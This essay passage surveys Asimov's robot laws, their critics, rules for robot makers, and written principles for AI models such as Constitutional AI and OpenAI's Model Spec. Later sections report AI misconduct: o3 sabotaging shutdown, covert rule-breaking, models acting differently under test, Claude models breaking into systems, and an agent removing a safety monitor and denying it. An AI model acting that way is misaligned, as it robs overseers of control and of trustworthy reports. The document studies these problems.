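The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing because they thought ethicists should decide it, not engineers. That is a fair reason not to settle whom to save, but hardly any ethicist would object to saving one person instead of none. Asimov had already suggested such a rule. In his later novels, Clarke reports, a robot that faces two equal evils picks one at random and then sticks to its choice. A would have needed both parts of this rule, because it reassessed its situation every half second and might have kept wavering even if it could choose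 at random.

The experiment also made the early steps of the procedure easy. A tracking system gave A everyone's position, the researchers gave it the hole's location, a laptop ran the simulations, and harm meant only one thing. A still failed to save anyone in 42% of the runs with two stand-ins. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four later experiments with more elaborate machines, in which a humanoid robot with an added software layer based on Asimov's laws kept a second humanoid from coming to harm.

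### One person or humanity

The laws protect "a human being", but they contain no rule for cases where protecting one person endangers many. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), vast computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. They slightly harm a few individuals for the good of everyone, and hide this by making deliberate mistakes, so that people go on believing they are needed.

Asimov made the principle explicit in *Robots and Empire* (1985) as the zeroth law, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, let it come to harm. He had good reason to, because a strict First Law would require a robot to protect one person even if humanity's survival were at stake.

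In the novel, though, a robot works out the new law for itself, as Béland and Legault (2019) stress in *Asimov et l'acceptabilité des robots*. The laws were supposed to keep robots under human control, but this one outranks all the laws people gave the robot. The new law may be wise, but people who wanted a guarantee would have to rely on the robot's judgment instead.

A human roboticist in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction. A robot can see an injury to a person, but it can only estimate an injury to humanity, and small errors in the estimate become enormous when multiplied by the world's population. If the robot believes an action has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, the expected gain is 8,000 lives, so it could justify killing thousands of people based on a very doubtful guess.

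Clarke thinks the zeroth law encourages paternalism. The robots of the later novels think they have better judgment than people and begin to steer human affairs, while people grow placid and their history becomes dull. The robots also come to count one another as "human" under the laws. This takeover is nonviolent, unlike the revolt that Asimov disliked in older stories.

### What the laws allow people to do to robots

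Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher who works in machine ethics, the study of how machines could take moral considerations into account when they act. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, she argues that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics even if robots follow them perfectly.

Anderson's main example is Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", about a robot called Andrew who wins his freedom in court but still has to obey the laws. Two bullies order him to take off his clothes and then to take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, the Third Law's requirement to protect himself ranks below it, and the First forbids him to fight back. He is saved only because a human friend arrives. Andrew seems to feel, to be aware of himself and to want his freedom. Anderson thinks such a being has moral standing, so forcing the laws on him is a kind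 of slavery.

The second half of the argument covers robots that feel nothing. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals but should treat them kindly, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards human beings. Anderson extends this to robots that resemble us. If the laws let people abuse such robots, people may learn to abuse each other. In the story, the bullies go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew.

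A story can't prove that cruelty spreads in this way, and the argument is weak for a welding arm, which nobody is likely to confuse with a person. The laws also don't explicitly allow people to mistreat robots. Anderson concedes this in the 2008 journal version, but argues that without any other principle people will naturally read the laws as permission. Letting robots refuse pointless orders to destroy themselves would partly fix the problem. Some planets in Asimov's later novels have a similar rule, which requires a legitimate reason for such an order, but it blurs the ranking of the Second and Third Laws.

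Anderson would replace the fixed ranking with an approach drawn from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A machine would have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one conflicts with it in the case at hand. It would learn which duty is stronger from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. This suits varied real dilemmas better than three ranked laws, but the machine's behaviour then depends on the examples it learns from, and ethicists still disagree about some of them.

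### More laws, or narrower ones

One response to these failures is to add laws. Clarke tried this by working out which extra rules Asimov's robots must be following to behave as they do in the stories. One rule stops a robot from acting unless the laws govern its actions, and another stops it from helping to build robots without laws. A third covers doing the job it was made for, and others apply to robots that supervise other robots. Clarke didn't think even this longer set would always produce good behaviour, and every added law creates new chances for conflict.

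Asimov's laws work better when they are narrower. A factory robot, for example, could follow three ranked rules modeled on his. First, it stops if anyone enters a marked area or if its arm presses on anything with more than a set force. Second, it does its job. Third, when it has a choice of movements, it picks the one that wears its motors least. Strict priority works well here because sensors can measure the hazard and a fixed limit defines what counts as harm. Once the force is below that limit, the top rule is satisfied and the robot can follow the other two, whereas a robot that had to make risk as small as possible would never start work.

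Critics of the laws sometimes overlook that "Runaround" and "Liar!" are evidence against using a few broad words to govern a machine that may meet any situation, but hardly evidence against a ranking of measured limits. Vie publique makes a similar distinction. Pre-programmed behaviour is effective in a controlled setting such as a factory but may fail in a home, because programmers can't foresee every condition there. They may also anticipate a condition incorrectly, so that the robot does the wrong thing instead of nothing.

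Stopping is safe only in some situations. A welding arm that stops when someone walks in has probably protected them. But if a robot's force sensor passes its limit while the robot is carrying a patient downstairs, switching itself off can't make anyone safer.

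## Who should follow the rules: machines or the people who make them

Someone has to decide what a robot should do on the stairs before it picks up a patient. Heudin's last step is to call on the people who make such decisions to reflect on ethics, individually and collectively. The publisher's description doesn't explain what this would require of an engineer, a company or a parliament.

### What Heudin told the French parliament

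Heudin spoke at a public hearing on AI held by the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology on 19 January 2017. His speech appears in the second volume of the inquiry's report, de Ganay and Gillot's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017).

He mainly called for educating the public about AI. He said people learned about it mostly from American blockbusters, which gave a distorted and very alarmist picture, while the actual work in laboratories was far more laborious. He was giving almost one lecture a week to reassure people. Much the same point about robots appears in the second step of the 2013 book.

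Heudin also proposed six levels of AI to replace the usual division into "weak" and "strong":

1. Worse than humans at specific tasks, where he put most existing systems.
2. Equal to humans at specific tasks.
3. Better than most humans at specific tasks, like the Go program AlphaGo.
4. Better than every human at specific tasks, which he considered utopian.
5. Better than humans at most tasks, which he thought was a very long way off.
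6. "Ultimate" AI, which he thought would never exist.

Level 4 already existed in chess programs, which had been stronger than any human player for about ten years. In the debate afterwards, Heudin said he distrusted talk of exponential progress, because discoveries tend to come suddenly after long periods of trial and error. That is a sensible reading of history, but he gave no reason for saying "never", and his confidence about level 5 is harder to justify if advances come with little warning.

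Heudin discussed only one risk at any length, unemployment. He thought the danger unproven because the countries with the most robots had the lowest unemployment. This is weak evidence, since a country with strong industry is likely to have both robots and jobs.

On regulation, he said only that a new tax would hold back French companies. He wanted AI to add to human intelligence, not replace it, and ended by calling ethical reflection "absolutely indispensable". He proposed no rule, committee or duty for makers. The speech was short, so he may have had more in mind, but others had already worked out such duties in some detail.

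### Duties for makers and owners

The French law article *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?* points out that Asimov's laws impose obligations only on robots. The best reason to impose them on people instead is that people can be held responsible. A court can fine a manufacturer, and the threat of a fine gives the manufacturer a reason to test a machine's brakes, but no penalty can deter a welding arm. People also make the most important decisions, such as whether to sell a machine at all and whether to use it near children.

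The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, kept the form of three laws but changed their content:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand control over to people smoothly and respects the other two laws.

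The rule about roles would help Clarke's robot security guard, which had to obey an intruder. The rule about handing over control addresses a familiar problem with automation, which may work well until something goes wrong and then leave a person only seconds to react. Only the rule about deployment applies directly to people, while the other two describe the kind of robot people should build.

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together experts, including Winfield, and the group wrote five *Principles of Robotics* for designers, builders and users. Under these principles, people should not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm, except for national security. They should make robots comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable, and assure their safety and security as they would for other products. They should not use a robot's apparent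 feelings to exploit vulnerable users. Anyone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. Asimov's First Law has no exception for national security, and an army could hardly use armed robots without one.

CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of digital research, took a different approach in *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014). It preferred to equip researchers to think about ethics as part of their work, and thought it pointless to set new ethical norms that might soon prove inadequate. It gave the unexpected boom in civilian drones as an example of how fast uses change. It advised research institutions to set up ethics committees that would judge practical questions case by case, as in the life sciences. Its 26 recommendations include several on autonomy, covering how to take back control from a robot, decisions made without the operator's knowledge,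 and keeping a record of what the robot did.

This is probably the closest of these documents to what Heudin asked for, because it covers both the individual researcher and collective discussion. But it is aimed at research, so it largely doesn't cover a company that buys a finished robot and uses it carelessly.

The European Parliament also tried to apply rules to companies. Mady Delvaux, who led its work on robotics, spoke at the same French hearing as Heudin. Four weeks later, Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. In it, Parliament said that Asimov's laws must be regarded as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a register of advanced robots, and in an annex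 it told designers to include an obvious way to switch a robot off.

Applying the laws to designers instead of robots changes what the laws mean. A designer cannot literally obey a robot owner's every order or sacrifice a robot to save a stranger. For a designer, the laws mean something like "make it safe, make it controllable and make it last", which is very close to Asimov's comparison with ordinary tools.

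None of the four documents binds anyone by itself. Murphy and Woods published a proposal in a journal, the British principles were meant for discussion, and CERNA gave an opinion. Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission never took up Parliament's most controversial idea, which was to give the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons". But product safety law already bound manufacturers, and a 2024 European directive made them liable for defective software as well as defective physical goods.

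### Why the machine needs norms too

The maker is usually absent when a machine acts. Suppose a company tells a software agent to cut its storage costs overnight, and the agent finds a folder of medical scans that seems to belong to nobody. Its designers never thought of this case and the staff are asleep, so whether the agent deletes the scans depends on what it takes into account. A court cannot restore deleted scans, though it may later make somebody pay for the loss.

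An agent with access to the internet may meet a far wider range of conditions than the home robots that Vie publique had in mind. The rules for people also partly depend on norms built into the machine. A robot can't respond to people according to their roles, or respect their privacy, unless its makers have given it a way to tell a nurse from a visitor or a private letter from a poster.

Makers might use the machine's norms as an excuse and blame the robot for its decision. The law can prevent this by keeping the maker liable. A liable maker can still give its machines rules, just as a haulage company that has to answer for its drivers' accidents still teaches them to drive carefully.

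### Training on written principles

Nobody knows how to write "be careful with other people's data" as a line of code that covers every case. Developers can write it as a sentence, however, and train a language model on it. Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described an influential way of doing this in *Constitutional AI*:

1. Researchers give the model a request that invites a harmful answer, such as help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
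2. They have it criticise its own answer using a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, and then rewrite the answer.
3. They train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The newly trained model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and an AI model chooses which answer in each pair fits a principle better.
5. The researchers use these choices to train a scoring model, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

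The scoring model gives each answer a numerical score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that A is better is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Training changes billions of numbers inside the model, making some answers more likely and others less likely. It produces nothing as distinct as the laws in a positronic brain. The model can therefore apply a principle beyond the cases people listed, but it may also fail to apply it in some of those cases.

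In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason from written principles against deception before it acted. In their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. This was a large improvement, but a rule that physically blocked such actions would have reduced the rate to zero.

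### Constitutions for robots

In Google DeepMind's AutoRT project, described in 2024, a language model chose tasks for a group of robots using a "robot constitution" that began with rules adapted from Asimov. More specific rules excluded tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The engineers also set the robots to stop if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

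Sermanet and colleagues (2025) went further in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They studied dangers that a robot can detect only if it knows what things are. A collision sensor, for example, won't stop a robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. They used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of dangerous or undesirable situations. A model has to judge what a robot should or shouldn't do in each one, and the researchers compare its answers with human judgements.

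They also had AI models write constitutions from such examples, then add exceptions and nuances to the rules. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3% agreement with people, higher than with no constitution or one written by people. At that rate, a robot would still misjudge about one case in six, which is far too often for a machine working alone in a kitchen.

*SciFi-Benchmark*, a companion study by Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), is relevant to Heudin's complaint about films. It turned decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly science fiction, into 9,056 questions. The fictional machines' decisions matched human values 21.2% of the time. Current models' decisions matched them 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with a generated one.

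Heudin was therefore right that fiction is a poor sample of how machines decide. But the models only had to pick the right answer to a question about a plot. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 might well have answered correctly if asked whether an AI should do that.

### Microsoft's code and OpenAI's Model Spec

Large companies now publish such principles for their own models. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes its starting premise that "people matter more than AI". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier cited Asimov in an essay proposing rules for both AI and people, which Digital Trends summarises in *Microsoft CEO's 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)*.

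Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

A rule about control is a better top priority than one about harm, though ranking it first looks like the strict ordering that would have made Asimov's robots nearly useless. A model can fully satisfy a rule about control by accepting stop orders and respecting restrictions, and then do its work.

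The draft shares another weakness with the three laws, because giving up isn't always safe. If an agent moving a hospital's patient records to a new system meets a restriction halfway and gives up, doctors may be left with half the records in each place. Any rule about accepting shutdown must also specify whose order counts.

OpenAI gives its models more room for judgement. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

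Constantin explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. This order of authority fills a gap in Asimov's Second Law, which requires robots to obey humans but does not specify whose orders take priority.

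OpenAI also rules out two behaviours that caused trouble in Asimov's stories. A model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as the robot does in "Liar!". It also should not privately decide what someone "really" wants or what society should choose, as the robots do under the zeroth law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up OpenAI's position as warning people when they are making a mistake but letting them make it.

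The Spec still has the First Law's problem with vague words. "Harm" is no easier to define in 2026 than in 1942, and the five values often conflict, as Mowshowitz points out. He adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the update to Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between the two, because OpenAI still relies on principles for action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

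One rule in the Spec is relevant to the break-ins of 2026. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. The objection is good because breaking into a computer was the direct aim of those tests.

### How anyone could check

Some of Microsoft's rules are fairly easy to test. A tester can order a model to stop mid-task and see whether it does. In tests published in 2025, Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A tester can also set a task that is impossible without breaking a rule, and see whether the model reports failure or cheats. But Microsoft had not yet used its draft rules in training when it published them. A revised version is supposed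 to guide development from 2027, so there is no model to check against it yet.

OpenAI's values are harder to test because people first have to agree on what counts as following them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also had three AI models judge whether answers complied with an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec, and the judges agreed only moderately. A compliance score doesn't mean much if judges can't agree on whether an answer broke the rules.

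A model that passes every test can still break the rules in use. If it passes *n* independent tests without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would commit 1,000 violations a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Schoen and colleagues found that models sometimes behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

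OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's account of what it did. They need records that the model can't alter, and only the people who run it can ensure that these records exist and that outsiders can read them.
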